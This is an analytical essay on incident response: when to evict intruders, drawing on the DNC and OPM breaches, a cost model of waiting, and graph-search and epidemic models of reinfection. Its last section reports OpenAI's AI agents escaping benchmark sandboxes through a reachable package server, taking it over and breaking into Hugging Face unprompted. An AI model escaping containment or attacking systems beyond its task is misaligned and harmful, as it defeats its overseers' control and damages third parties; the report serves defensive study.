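The preparation didn't stay secret. On 31 May, ten days before the DNC eviction began, one of the officers searched for information about the security company and what it had published on the group's malware. The next day the group tried to delete its traces from the DCCC network. The indictment doesn't explain how the officers found out. They may have read the defenders' messages. According to Meza, in *The DNC's cybersecurity team was in 'the cyber equivalent of hand-to-hand combat'*, Russian hackers may have intercepted them. Between about 25 May and 1 June, while the investigators were already at work, the officers stole thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server. CrowdStrike says it had no sensor in place that detected data leaving the network.

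The evictions closed the main way in. On 20 June, after CrowdStrike had disabled the malware at the DCCC, the officers tried for more than seven hours to reconnect to it and failed. They also tried passwords they had stolen earlier. Some stolen credentials had still worked shortly after 14 June, when the group used them to alter the DCCC's website.

SecureWorld, citing figures from the DNC's later lawsuit, reported that the party retired 140 servers, rebuilt 11 others, and wiped and reinstalled 180 computers. That is far more than the 33 machines in the indictment, but the 33 cover only one of the two groups, and a plaintiff has reason to count its losses generously. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the DNC paid CrowdStrike more than $410,000 during the election cycle. The sum may cover more than the eviction, since The Hill's *CrowdStrike to work on DNC’s cybersecurity* quoted the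 party's acting chair as saying that the company had also monitored the systems around the clock for several weeks.

The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia alleges that a Linux version of the malware stayed on the DNC network until about October, four months after the eviction. This is weak evidence that the defenders missed a machine and the eviction failed, because the grand jury doesn't allege that anyone used the malware after June. A DNC spokesperson said in Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers* (2018) that the team had quarantined the malware in June, and that the party had no information suggesting it had successfully communicated with its controllers since. Both accounts can be true, because a quarantined program can still be on the network.

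A break-in that September is more troubling. The officers got into DNC computers hosted by an outside cloud provider, where the party was testing data-analysis software. They made backup copies with the provider's own tools and moved them to accounts they had opened with the same provider. According to CrowdStrike's timeline, they took about 300 gigabytes. CrowdStrike says there is no sign of later breaches on any DNC machine that its software protected, but that does not rule out breaches on machines without it.

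The indictment doesn't explain how the officers got into the cloud computers. They may have used a credential that survived the June eviction, or they may have broken in again. Either way, the theft didn't depend on a connection to the network that CrowdStrike had rebuilt.

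## When to act: the cost of waiting against the cost of missing a foothold

While CrowdStrike prepared the eviction at the Democratic National Committee, the intruders were still copying the party's email. Any team that plans a simultaneous eviction runs this risk, because it leaves the intruder in place while it looks for the remaining footholds. If the team acts too early, it will probably miss a foothold that the intruder can use to return. The team has to weigh these two risks when it chooses a date, usually without knowing how large either is.

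### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees and ran the background checks for most agencies' security clearances. The main account of how intruders stole those records is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Krebs on Security (2016) sets out the report's timeline.

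On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that somebody was taking data out of its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, rather than expel them, and did so for two months with help from US-CERT, the FBI and the NSA.

In May, X1 got close to the background files and installed programs that record keystrokes on the workstations of several database administrators. OPM decided to remove it. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," said Jeff Wagner, its director of IT security operations, according to CBS News. Staff planned the removal for a three-day weekend at the end of the month and called it the "Big Bang". They reset the administrators' accounts, replaced the user accounts that X1 had compromised, and took the compromised machines offline. The committee dates the removal to 27 May, and at the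 time OPM was confident it had worked.

A second intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in on 7 May with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM, and had installed malware and a backdoor. OPM had been monitoring its network more closely since March, but not closely enough to see this, according to a committee staffer in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

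X2 remained in the network after the Big Bang and copied the background records in July and August, then 4.2 million personnel records in December. It began stealing fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April, 323 days after the Big Bang. By then the intruders had taken background records on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the committee, told reporters that OPM could have prevented the later thefts if it had secured its data in March 2014 and "pulled the plug" to protect the clearance database, Dark Reading reported. Tom's Hardware's summary of the findings, *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*, lists the decision to watch X1 for months among the major causes of the breach.

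X2 arrived 48 days into the wait, but a faster eviction alone would probably not have kept X2 out. At the time, 99% of OPM's users needed only a password to log in, and X2 had a contractor's working password. If OPM had expelled X1 on 21 March and changed nothing else, that password would presumably still have worked on 7 May.

The stronger criticism is that OPM did too little with the two months. The committee concluded that requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins would have shut the intruder out, but OPM introduced this only in early 2015. Federal rules had long required it of every agency, so OPM could have introduced it during the wait as overdue compliance, without revealing much to X1. GCN (2016), a government technology magazine, considered the two months of monitoring acceptable but was more critical of OPM for deploying a detection tool from the security company Cylance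 only after discovering X2.

The case also shows the risk of relying on a single eviction. The Big Bang may well have removed X1, but OPM had planned it around X1's footholds and didn't know about anyone else's. The committee suspects that the two intruders were working together, though OPM had said they were unrelated. Committee staff think X2 may have used manuals and other information that X1 had collected, according to SecurityWeek. If the two were working together, the group never lost access, and X2 was in effect its reserve foothold.

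Piecemeal removal wouldn't have found X2 either. Better monitoring after the Big Bang might have, and OPM had at least a month between then and the first big theft.

The committee complained that OPM answered its requests slowly and failed to preserve all the relevant evidence, and it couldn't establish exactly how and when the attackers first got in. The earliest known breach dates from November 2013, but US-CERT found malware from 2012, according to CyberScoop. The committee's Democrats published a rebuttal that put some of the blame on contractors.

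### A simple model of waiting

A simple model shows how the two costs interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the intruder has N footholds, and the defenders find each one independently at a rate of λ per day. The probability that they have found a given foothold by day t is p = 1 − e^(−λt), and the probability that they have found all of them is p^N. If λ is 0.1, they take ten days on average to find a given foothold. The chance that they have found every foothold reaches 90% after about 34 days if there are three, and 46 days if there are ten.

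Seven more footholds add only 12 days because the defenders are looking for all of them at once. A hundred would take 69 days. But when there are many footholds, the first weeks of waiting achieve very little. After one week, the chance that the defenders have found every foothold is 13% if there are three and about 0.1% if there are ten. After two weeks, the chances are 43% and 6%.

Now suppose that each day of waiting costs c, for instance because the intruder steals more files, and that an eviction that misses a foothold costs F. The expected cost of evicting on day t is then

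C(t) = ct + F(1 − p^N).

The table gives the date with the lowest expected cost, and in brackets the chance that the defenders have found everything by then.

| One day of waiting, as a share of the cost of failure | 3 footholds | 10 footholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Day 57 (99%) | Day 69 (99%) |
| 1% | Day 33 (90%) | Day 45 (89%) |
| 2% | Day 25 (78%) | Day 37 (78%) |
| 3% | Day 20 (65%) | At once |
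| 5% | At once | At once |

As each day of waiting does more harm, the best date to act moves earlier gradually and then jumps to day zero. The jump comes when a day of waiting does about 3.2% as much harm as a failed eviction if there are three footholds, or 2.1% if there are ten. On day zero the defenders haven't found anything, so an eviction is bound to fail in this model. Acting at once therefore means giving up on a complete eviction and containing whatever the defenders can see.

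More footholds are a reason to wait longer if waiting does little harm, but a reason to act immediately if it does a lot. Starting to wait and then giving up early can be worse than either. With ten footholds, a team that stops waiting after two weeks has let the intruder work all that time for a 6% chance of success.

Finding footholds twice as fast (λ = 0.2) moves the best dates to act from days 33 and 45 to days 20 and 26, if a day of waiting costs 1% as much as a failure. Waiting also remains worthwhile at twice the daily cost.

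OPM acted on day 68. In the model, a team looking for ten footholds would have a 99% chance of having found them all by then. OPM had no realistic chance of finding every foothold, because its tools couldn't detect X2's malware. The model's most misleading feature is probably its assumption that every foothold is eventually found.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the intruder has a foothold the defenders' tools can't detect. The chance of success then can't exceed 80%, however long the defenders wait. Yet with three footholds and a loss of 1% for each day of waiting, the best day to evict moves only from day 33 to day 31. A team that suspects it has missed such a foothold therefore gains little by changing the date. It needs better tools, or an eviction wide enough to remove footholds it hasn't found.

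The number of footholds is fixed in this model, but a real intruder may keep adding more during the search. Several dates in the table fall within the four to eight weeks Aldridge described, but that follows from the choice of λ and doesn't support his advice.

Nobody seems to have the data to replace these invented numbers. *The Forgotten Factor* (2023), a paper by incident responders at the security company WithSecure, began as an attempt to build a calculator for deciding when to strike. They gave up on the calculator partly because the industry had never recorded the key data.

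### Containment within an hour

The incident response team at General Electric (GE) followed almost the opposite policy. Richard Bejtlich, who led the team, describes the policy in Corelight's *Countering network resident threats*. In 2008, GE's chief information officer, Gary Reiner, asked the team how long it took to deal with an intrusion. He then said he wanted the most serious cases contained within an hour of detection.

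GE had more than 300,000 employees in dozens of businesses, and Reiner let the businesses decide how to meet the target. Some built up their own response teams, while others retired old computers that intruders kept breaking into or disconnected many machines. Bejtlich writes that the company as a whole was meeting the target after eight or nine months.

Some managers thought taking a compromised machine off the network was too harsh. They could ask for an exception, but then had to explain themselves to Reiner once a month, which greatly reduced the number of requests.

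The target applied to intruders working for foreign governments, who are among those best suited to Aldridge's slow and secret preparation, so the disagreement is about how to treat the same kind of adversary. Bejtlich says his team didn't play whack-a-mole, because it ordered containment only when an intrusion fitted criteria it had already developed from intelligence about the intruders. His account shows that a very large company can contain machines within an hour, but not whether doing so kept the intruders out, because he doesn't report how often they came back.

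In *Brainwashed by The Cult of the Quick* (2014), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich advises teams to contain an intrusion as fast as possible, provided they can scope it to the best of their ability. He thinks fast containment is less likely to work for a team that regularly learns about its intruders from outsiders. Such a team would probably disconnect the first victim it identified and leave dozens, hundreds or thousands of others to the intruder.

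OPM learned about X1 from US-CERT and failed to notice X2 for almost a year. By Bejtlich's standard, it was poorly prepared for rapid containment in March 2014. Shutting down its systems might have protected the clearance database, as Chaffetz argued, but OPM could hardly have known what else X1 controlled.

The model also suggests that to have a 90% chance of finding ten footholds within an hour, a team would have to find each one in about 13 minutes on average. If there is only one foothold, an average of 26 minutes is enough. The one-hour target is therefore much more realistic when the intruder has just arrived.

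CrowdStrike promotes a later version, the 1-10-60 rule, for this situation. It allows 1 minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to understand it, and 60 to contain and remove it, so that the team can finish before the intruder reaches a second machine.

### NIST's warning

The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide is more opposed to waiting. It calls delayed containment "dangerous" because the intruder could gain more powerful access or compromise other systems. It allows defenders to watch an attacker in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attacker can do little harm, but says they should not monitor the attacker in any other way. It also says that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised machine against somebody else.

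This edition was in force when OPM decided to watch X1 on its live network with help from other government agencies. OPM was therefore acting against the government's own guidance.

The 2025 edition is milder. NIST writes that an intentional delay "can be dangerous", and the passage on sandboxes no longer rules out other monitoring and no longer mentions liability. NIST still tells responders to consult their lawyers before redirecting an attacker to a sandbox. Elsewhere it asks them to balance recovering quickly against observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly, which leaves the decision to them.

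Fast containment has risks too. The 2012 guide warns that disconnecting an infected computer can cause damage if the malware wipes or encrypts the disk when it loses contact with another machine.

### The case for waiting, and a challenge to it

Those who favour waiting can answer that a team can contain within an hour only what it has already seen. If an intruder has been inside for a year, that may be a small part of the whole, and containing it shows the intruder what the defenders know. They also don't recommend waiting in every case. Aldridge makes an exception for a backdoor spotted within hours, which is close to Bejtlich's condition. The two schools largely agree about recent intrusions and differ more over long-established intruders on networks where the defenders can't see much.

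WithSecure thinks the argument for waiting has become weaker even there. It traces the idea of waiting for the best moment to a 2010 Mandiant report. That advice concerned intruders working for governments, and it came before defenders widely used software that continuously records what happens on each machine. With such software, defenders can act on incomplete knowledge and watch for whatever they missed.

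The company also thinks that responders exaggerate how well intruders adapt. In its work, intruders went dormant after a defensive action in less than 1% of cases. It found fewer than a handful of cases in which an intruder quickly changed all its methods during a single compromise. It argues that most attackers want money and employ less skilled people who follow a playbook. Ransomware has also made it riskier to leave an intruder in place for a few more days.

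These figures don't refute Aldridge, because an intruder who went quiet and escaped notice wouldn't be in WithSecure's count. The percentage also covers all the company's cases, whereas Aldridge was writing about targeted intrusions, and the few dormant intruders WithSecure saw were politically motivated. An intruder also doesn't have to change every method. WithSecure accepts that one missed machine or credential may be enough to let the intruder back in.

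The company relies on defenders noticing the intruder's return in time, and it sells the monitoring this requires. By its estimate, defenders should be no more than 5 to 15 minutes behind an active intruder. A team that has to collect and analyse evidence from each machine separately will be at least four hours behind, and often eight or more.

WithSecure recommends combining the two approaches. In small incidents, defenders should remove the intruder immediately. In larger ones, if the intruder is close to stealing data or doing serious damage, they should quickly take limited steps, such as isolating a machine or restricting internet access, and accept that the intruder may still have a way in. They can carry out a planned removal once they know more. WithSecure says an experienced team with good monitoring can do this within 72 hours of detecting the incident. If that is right, much of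 the old dispute disappears, because waiting three days is far less risky than waiting four to eight weeks.

### Conditions that favour each approach

The intruder's purpose largely determines how much harm to expect from each day of waiting. If a criminal has a 5% chance each day of encrypting the network, and that would do as much damage as a failed eviction, the expected harm from waiting a day is 5% of the harm from a failed eviction. In the model, defenders should then act at once whether there are three footholds or ten. WithSecure advises against leaving such an intruder in place over a weekend, because criminals usually do their damage outside business hours.

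Defenders usually have more time to investigate before acting when an intruder is stealing information quietly. If a spy has been reading an organisation's files for two years, another week adds about 1% to the period of access. WithSecure considers it reasonable to investigate for a few more days when a politically motivated intruder has been inside for more than three months and is now idle.

However, waiting can suddenly become riskier, even when the intruder is a spy. OPM could issue new passwords but not new fingerprints. Defenders who decide to watch should therefore agree in advance which action by the intruder will end the wait. OPM stopped waiting when the intruder put keystroke recorders on the database administrators' machines.

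A single recent foothold is a reason to act immediately, since there is little else to find. If there are many, a half-finished search helps little, so a team should begin a long wait only if it can wait until the search is complete. Defenders never know the real number, but WithSecure considers a team ready to act once it has identified the intruder's main methods and no longer finds new ones on newly discovered machines. This test could have misled OPM, though, because a team that has stopped learning anything new about one intruder may know nothing about a second.

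Good visibility makes a short wait more productive and makes immediate action safer, because defenders are more likely to notice if the intruder returns. With poor visibility, defenders who act early will miss footholds, and may still not find them if they wait.

Defenders who know little about an intrusion can compensate by acting more broadly. WithSecure expects such a team to isolate more machines and reset every password on the network, which disrupts normal business more. The measures reported for the Big Bang were narrower, covering administrators and users whose accounts OPM knew X1 had compromised. Resetting every password, including those of contractors, would have cancelled the one X2 had used to get in, but it would not have removed X2's backdoor. To remove that, OPM would have had to rebuild machines it had no reason to suspect.

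## When cleaning a few machines at a time can work: models of reinfection

Rebuilding a machine removes the intruder from it, but an intruder who still controls a neighbouring machine may retake it within the hour, which is called recontamination. If machines are recontaminated faster than the team can clean them, piecemeal remediation never finishes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how many machines a team must handle at once to prevent recontamination. The number depends more on which machines can reach which others than on the size of the network.

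Call two machines linked if an intruder who controls either one can get into the other.

### Searching for an intruder nobody can see

In 1976, Torrence Parsons asked how many searchers it would take to find a person lost in a dark cave system, however that person moved. He got the idea from an article in the *Southwestern Cavers Journal*, according to *An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching* (Fomin and Thilikos, 2008). In the mathematical version, the lost person becomes a fugitive who can move at any speed. *The complexity of searching a graph* (1988) describes the fugitive as also knowing where all the searchers are.

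Node search, Kirousis and Papadimitriou's variant from *Interval graphs and searching* (1985), best fits the cleaning of a network. At the start, the whole network counts as contaminated. The team can hold a machine, for instance by disconnecting it to reinstall it, and the intruder can then neither be on it nor pass through it. When the team releases the machine, it is clean, but it is contaminated again at once if the intruder can reach it from a contaminated machine without passing through a held one.

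These assumptions are harsh on the team, which makes the results more useful. The team never finds out where the intruder is, so it needs a complete map of the links but no list of infected machines. Tipping off the intruder does no harm, because the intruder already knows everything the team does. A plan that works in this model would work even if the intruder had read it, and no matter how fast the intruder reacted, which matters when the intruder is an AI agent.

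Suppose 100 machines form a chain, each linked only to the one before and the one after. The team holds machines 1 and 2, releases 1, holds 3, releases 2, and so on to the end. This clears the whole chain, and the team never holds more than two machines at a time. If it could hold only one, it would have to release machine 1 before holding machine 2, and the intruder could return to machine 1.

Now suppose the network is flat, meaning that every machine can reach every other. If the team can hold only 99 of the 100 machines at once, the intruder can stay on the last one. To hold that one, the team has to release another, and the intruder moves to the released machine. In this model, simultaneous eviction from all 100 machines is therefore the only plan that works in a flat network.

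In the final example, the 100 machines are divided into ten groups of ten. Within a group every machine can reach every other, but the groups form a chain with a single link between neighbours. The team holds all of group 1, then releases nine machines and keeps the one linked to group 2. The nine are safe because an intruder can reach them only through the held machine. The team then holds the machine at the other end of the link, releases the last machine of group 1, and holds the rest of group 2. The team never has to hold more than ten machines at a time, but it does need to hold ten because each group is a small flat network.

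The general rule uses a number called pathwidth. The team reaches the machines in some order, and after each one it has to keep holding every machine already reached that still has a link to a later one. The largest number held this way depends on the order, and the pathwidth is the smallest value that any order can give. It is 1 for the chain, 99 for the flat network and 9 for the ten groups. The team has to hold one machine more than the pathwidth, because it must hold the next machine in line before it can release any of the others. *The Vertex Separation and Search Number of a Graph* (Ellis, Sudborough and Turner, 1994) sets out the results behind this rule.

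In this model, letting the intruder retake some machines for a while does not reduce the number of searchers a team needs. LaPaugh (1993), in *Recontamination does not help to search a graph*, proved this for a closely related version of the game, and Kirousis and Papadimitriou extended the result to node search. *Monotonicity in graph searching* (1991) gives another proof that the best plan never has to clear anything twice.

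Responders may meet an exception if they want the cleaned part of the network to stay in one piece. ANSSI's defenders may want this because they build a clean core and work outwards from it. *A linear fixed parameter tractable algorithm for connected pathwidth* (2020) gives a similar reason, that searchers may need secure channels between them. Fomin and Thilikos report that this requirement nearly doubles the number of searchers needed on some networks. Letting the intruder retake something can then reduce the number, according to *From Pathwidth to Connected Pathwidth* (2010). Recontamination can also help in the clearing problem studied in *Lions and Contamination* (2026), although pathwidth plus one searchers are still always enough there.

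Finding the exact pathwidth of a large network is generally impractical because the problem is NP-complete (no known method stays fast as networks grow), though it is easy for networks without loops. In other cases, a team can choose a sensible cleaning order and count how many machines it requires them to clean at once. That number will be enough, though it may not be the minimum.

### Gateways, shared servers and shared passwords

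Real groups of machines rarely form a chain. If each of the ten groups has one gateway machine, and every gateway can reach every other, holding 14 machines at a time is enough. The team cleans five groups one after another and keeps holding their gateways. It then holds all ten gateways at once, releases the first five, and cleans the remaining groups.

Most organisations also have servers that every machine uses for logins, files or software updates. If one such server is added and linked to all 100 machines in the chained groups, the team has to hold 11 machines. The server has to be one of the 11 throughout, or the intruder could use it to return to any group. This is close to ANSSI's treatment of the trusted core. The server doesn't have to stay offline the whole time, as long as the intruder can't get into it.

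A shared password does much more damage. If the same local administrator password works on all 100 machines and nothing blocks the connections between them, an intruder who has it can go from any machine to any other. The groups then no longer limit the intruder's movement, and the number rises from 10 to 100.

### When every machine is cleaned separately

Graph searching requires a team that can hold machines in a planned order, but in many organisations, separate departments rebuild machines whenever they notice a problem. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005) studied this kind of independent cleaning with a model from epidemiology.

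In this model, an infected machine infects each clean neighbour at an average rate β. Each infected machine becomes clean after a random time, at an average rate δ, and can be reinfected immediately. The infection always dies out eventually, because at some point all the machines will happen to be clean at once, so the question is how long that takes.

The answer depends on ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix. The matrix is a table with a row and a column for every machine, containing a 1 where two machines have a link and a 0 where they don't. If every machine has the same number of links, ρ is that number. Otherwise it lies between the average and the highest number of links, because well-connected machines count for more. Ganesh and colleagues prove that the infection dies out quickly if

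β/δ < 1/ρ.

For n machines, the average time until the last infection disappears is then at most (ln n + 1)/(δ − βρ), even if every machine starts infected.

The proof allows a machine to have several infections at once and counts each one, so it can overstate the number of infected machines but not understate it. Each infection produces new ones at rate β along each of its machine's links and disappears at rate δ. In the fastest-growing pattern of infections, the total changes at a rate of βρ − δ. If that rate is negative, the infections die away exponentially.

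The flat network has a ρ of 99, and the chain of ten groups has a ρ of about 9.2, slightly more than the nine links most machines have. Suppose an infected machine infects any particular neighbour once in 30 days on average, and defenders clean it after one day on average. In the segmented network, βρ is about 0.31 per day, well below the cleaning rate of 1 per day. The infection disappears within about eight days on average, even if every machine is infected at the start.

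In the flat network, however, the same intruder spreads despite the same defenders, because an infected machine surrounded by clean ones infects 3.3 others a day. The infection levels off at about 70 machines. With only about 30 clean machines left, each infected machine infects an average of one other a day, which matches the rate of cleaning. The defenders clean about 70 machines a day, but about as many become infected. At these rates, clearing the whole network by chance would take more than a billion billion years on average.

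Times this long are typical of large flat networks above the threshold. Ganesh and colleagues show that the average time grows exponentially with a power of the number of machines. To get below the threshold in the example, the defenders would have to clean each machine within an average of about seven hours of its infection, instead of a day.

The table compares several layouts. The last column gives the longest average time to cleaning that still guarantees the infection will end quickly, assuming it crosses each link once every 30 days.

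| Layout of 100 machines | Held at once in a planned search | ρ | Clean within, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2.0 | 15 days |
| One server linked to 99 machines | 2 | 9.9 | 3.0 days |
| Ten groups in a chain | 10 | 9.2 | 3.3 days |
| Ten groups with linked gateways | 14 | 11.5 | 2.6 days |
| Ten groups in a chain, plus a shared server | 11 | 15.6 | 1.9 days |
| Flat network | 100 | 99 | 7 hours |

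The server linked to 99 machines shows how much coordination can help. A coordinated team keeps the server clean while cleaning the other machines one by one. If everyone cleans independently, the server keeps getting reinfected and spreading the infection. Ganesh and colleagues find that on networks of this shape, the outcome also depends on which machines are infected at the start. If the server is clean and only a few of the other machines are infected, the infection nearly always dies out quickly, even at infection rates where it could otherwise last a very long time.

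Later work extends the threshold to other conditions. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2012), in *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*, separate the effect of the network's shape from that of the virus for a broad class of models, including some with temporary or partial immunity. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, consider machines that can't catch the infection again, as when a patch closes the only way in. In that case, an infection that starts on a few machines stays small below the threshold.

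### Cleaning in a planned order with a small team

A team too small to hold a whole group of machines at once may still be able to choose which ones to clean next. *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2014) keeps the epidemic model's random infections but lets defenders choose where to use a limited cleaning capacity as the infection develops.

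The relevant number here is the cutwidth. It is again found by comparing orders of cleaning, but by the number of links between the machines already cleaned and the rest, since the infection can return through any of these links. Each order has a point at which there are the most links, and the cutwidth is the lowest such maximum among all orders. Halfway through a flat network, 50 clean machines are each linked to 50 infected ones, which makes 2,500 links. In the ten groups, the maximum comes halfway through a group, when five clean machines are each linked to five infected ones, which makes 25 links.

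At one infection per link every 30 days, 2,500 links produce about 83 new infections a day, and 25 links produce fewer than one. A team that can clean five machines a day should make steady progress through the segmented network, provided it deals quickly with any cleaned machine that is reinfected. Independent cleaning of the same network would need a capacity of about 30 machines a day at the start, when all 100 are infected. To get past the halfway point on the flat network, even a team with a good plan would have to clean more than 83 machines a day, which is almost a simultaneous eviction.

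The theorems concern what happens as networks grow while the number of links per machine stays limited, so they don't strictly cover a flat network. *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (2015) proves that when cleaning capacity grows more slowly than the network, it can end an infection quickly only if the cutwidth also grows more slowly than the network. Otherwise, even the best choice of machines can't make up for the lack of capacity. In that case, *A lower bound on the performance of dynamic curing policies for epidemics on graphs* (2015) shows that if every machine starts infected, the expected time to end the infection grows exponentially with the number of machines.

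A team without enough capacity can instead remove links, as in *Dynamic Curing and Network Design in SIS Epidemic Processes* (2022). For responders, this means segmenting the network during the incident. Choosing the links and the cleaning order together is difficult because each removal can change the best order. The intruder may notice the segmentation, but with fewer links it also has fewer ways to respond.

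### Renewing secrets faster than an intruder can collect them

Cleaning a machine doesn't invalidate the secrets an intruder copied from it. Schemes from proactive security research therefore renew secrets regularly, on the assumption that there will always be an intruder somewhere.

In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) imagined an intruder who moves through a network like a virus. The intruder may control up to a fixed fraction of the machines in each round, and over time may have controlled every one. They showed that the network as a whole can still compute correctly if it stores and processes information with enough redundancy and defenders detect infected machines as fast as the intruder infects new ones.

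*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to protecting a single long-lived secret, such as the signing key for federated login. The method splits the secret into shares and puts one on each server. With five servers, any three shares are enough to recover the secret, but two reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The defenders choose a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and give each server the value at its own number. Servers 1 to 5 get 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Anyone with the shares of servers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. (The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that two shares don't even hint at the size of the secret.)

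After a week, the servers renew the shares by adding a curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as 5x + x². The new shares are 18, 35, 58, 87 and 122. The secret is still 7, since 3 × 18 − 3 × 35 + 58 = 7. In the real protocol, each server contributes a random curve, so no server knows the total change to the other servers' shares. All the servers then erase their old shares.

An intruder on servers 1 and 2 in the first week copies the shares 12 and 21. Defenders remove the intruder from both servers before the renewal. In the second week, the intruder gets into server 3 and copies 58. Combining the three shares gives 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 58 = 31, which is not the secret. The intruder could eventually visit all five servers without learning the secret, as long as it never gets three shares from the same week. Herzberg and colleagues point out that if a secret has to last five years, weekly renewal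 cuts the time available for collecting enough shares from five years to one week.

The limit applies to a whole period rather than to any one moment. Suppose the intruder stays on servers 1 and 2 during the renewal, then leaves server 1 and breaks into server 3. It was never on more than two servers at once, but it has three shares from the second week. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count any server the intruder controls during a renewal toward the limit for both the week before and the week after.

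The scheme also works only if the intruder controls fewer than half the servers in any period, or no more than two of five. The other three can then restore a share that the intruder has destroyed, without revealing it to one another. To destroy the secret, the intruder would have to damage three shares in the same week.

The servers also renew the keys they use to identify themselves to one another. Each server signs its new key with its old one. A former intruder who kept a copy of the old key could sign a false replacement, but the real server would announce its own, and the other servers would receive two conflicting keys with valid signatures. The conflict shows that somebody has compromised the server, and defenders have to restart it from a clean state.

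The protocol depends on a common clock and prompt message delivery, so an intruder might attack it by slowing servers or delaying their messages. Zhou, Schneider and van Renesse (2005), in *APSS*, designed a version that needs neither and can withstand some of these attacks.

### What the models leave out

These results are all proved mathematically, so there is little doubt about them if their assumptions hold. But defenders often can't check those assumptions during a real intrusion.

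A graph search treats every machine on the map as infected, so it can remove footholds that nobody has found, if the cleaning removes them. But it doesn't cover anything missing from the map. If a machine at an outside cloud provider, like those in the Democratic National Committee case, is linked to the network and left unguarded, the intruder can return from it after every clean-up. In the epidemic model, that machine would be a source of infection that never disappears.

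The models also assume that cleaning a machine removes the intruder completely. Herzberg and colleagues say they rely on the system's managers to install correct programs and keys when they restart a server. If an intruder has altered the software that the team reinstalls, each rebuild brings the intruder back, as would have happened to a SolarWinds customer that reinstalled an affected version of Orion.

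Shared credentials create links that a network map doesn't show. Defenders would have to map the accounts and keys each machine accepts as well as its cables and firewall rules, much as CISA does when it defines the trust boundary. Few organisations are likely to have a complete version of such a map before an incident.

Another weakness of the epidemic models is that they keep the infection rate constant, whereas a real intruder may speed up once defenders act, as Barracuda's did. If the intruder in the segmented example reacts to the cleaning by infecting each neighbour every 5 days instead of every 30, βρ rises to about 1.8 per day. The guarantee then requires defenders to clean each machine within about 13 hours, so cleaning within a day is no longer enough. A planned search doesn't have this problem because it assumes the fastest possible intruder.

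None of these models of reinfection includes the harm an intruder does during the cleanup, which the model of waiting counted as a daily loss. A team that cleans ten machines at a time may eventually clear the network, but the intruder can still steal from the last groups of machines until the team reaches them.

### Segmentation, short-lived credentials and routine rebuilding

For defenders, the most useful result is that segmentation, or dividing a network into parts with few connections between them, reduces how much they have to do at once. They still have to clean all the machines within each part together. With the ten groups, that means cleaning ten machines at once, which a team could probably do in an evening without taking the whole organisation offline. If the boundaries hold, the team can clean the network one group at a time.

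The boundaries between groups have to apply to passwords as well as connections. If an organisation uses firewalls to divide its network into ten groups but keeps the same administrator password everywhere, the network may still be flat. Giving every machine a different administrator password could do more to limit the scope of an eviction than adding another firewall.

Short-lived credentials work much like renewed shares, because whatever an intruder steals soon stops working. For this to help, the old credential must stop working, which is why defenders reset krbtgt twice, and the intruder must not be able to obtain the new one. If a machine gets a fresh login token every hour by presenting a key that lasts a year, an intruder who copies the key can get fresh tokens too. Renewal also helps little while the intruder is still on the machine, so defenders need to combine it with rebuilding.

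Routine rebuilding means reinstalling machines on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. Since rebuilding a clean machine does no harm in the epidemic model, defenders don't need to know which ones are infected. But they may have to rebuild very often. If machines in the segmented network stay infected for an average of 30 days, the guarantee covers only an intruder who takes more than about 276 days to cross a given link. Monthly rebuilding may remove a forgotten backdoor, but it won't keep up with an active intruder.

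The rebuilding order can matter as much as the pace. Suppose an organisation with the ten groups can rebuild ten machines a day. If it rebuilds one from each group, each goes back among nine that may be infected, and a fast intruder can retake all ten rebuilt machines that night. If it instead rebuilds a whole group each day, and keeps the link to the next group closed until that group is clean too, it can clear the network in ten days with the same amount of work.

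## OpenAI's attempts to remove its own agents in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI finished rebuilding a server that its own AI agents had taken over. Less than two days later, agents were on the internet again. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block such work, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. But they could reach a package server that supplied their software, and they found weaknesses in it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

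No human directed the attack. In the technical report published that August, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had never intended to release. A few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI controlled the computers running both models, so it could stop the intruders there.

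METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, checked part of this account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the account of the later removal comes from the company, which hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings.

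| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the run continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt package server goes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
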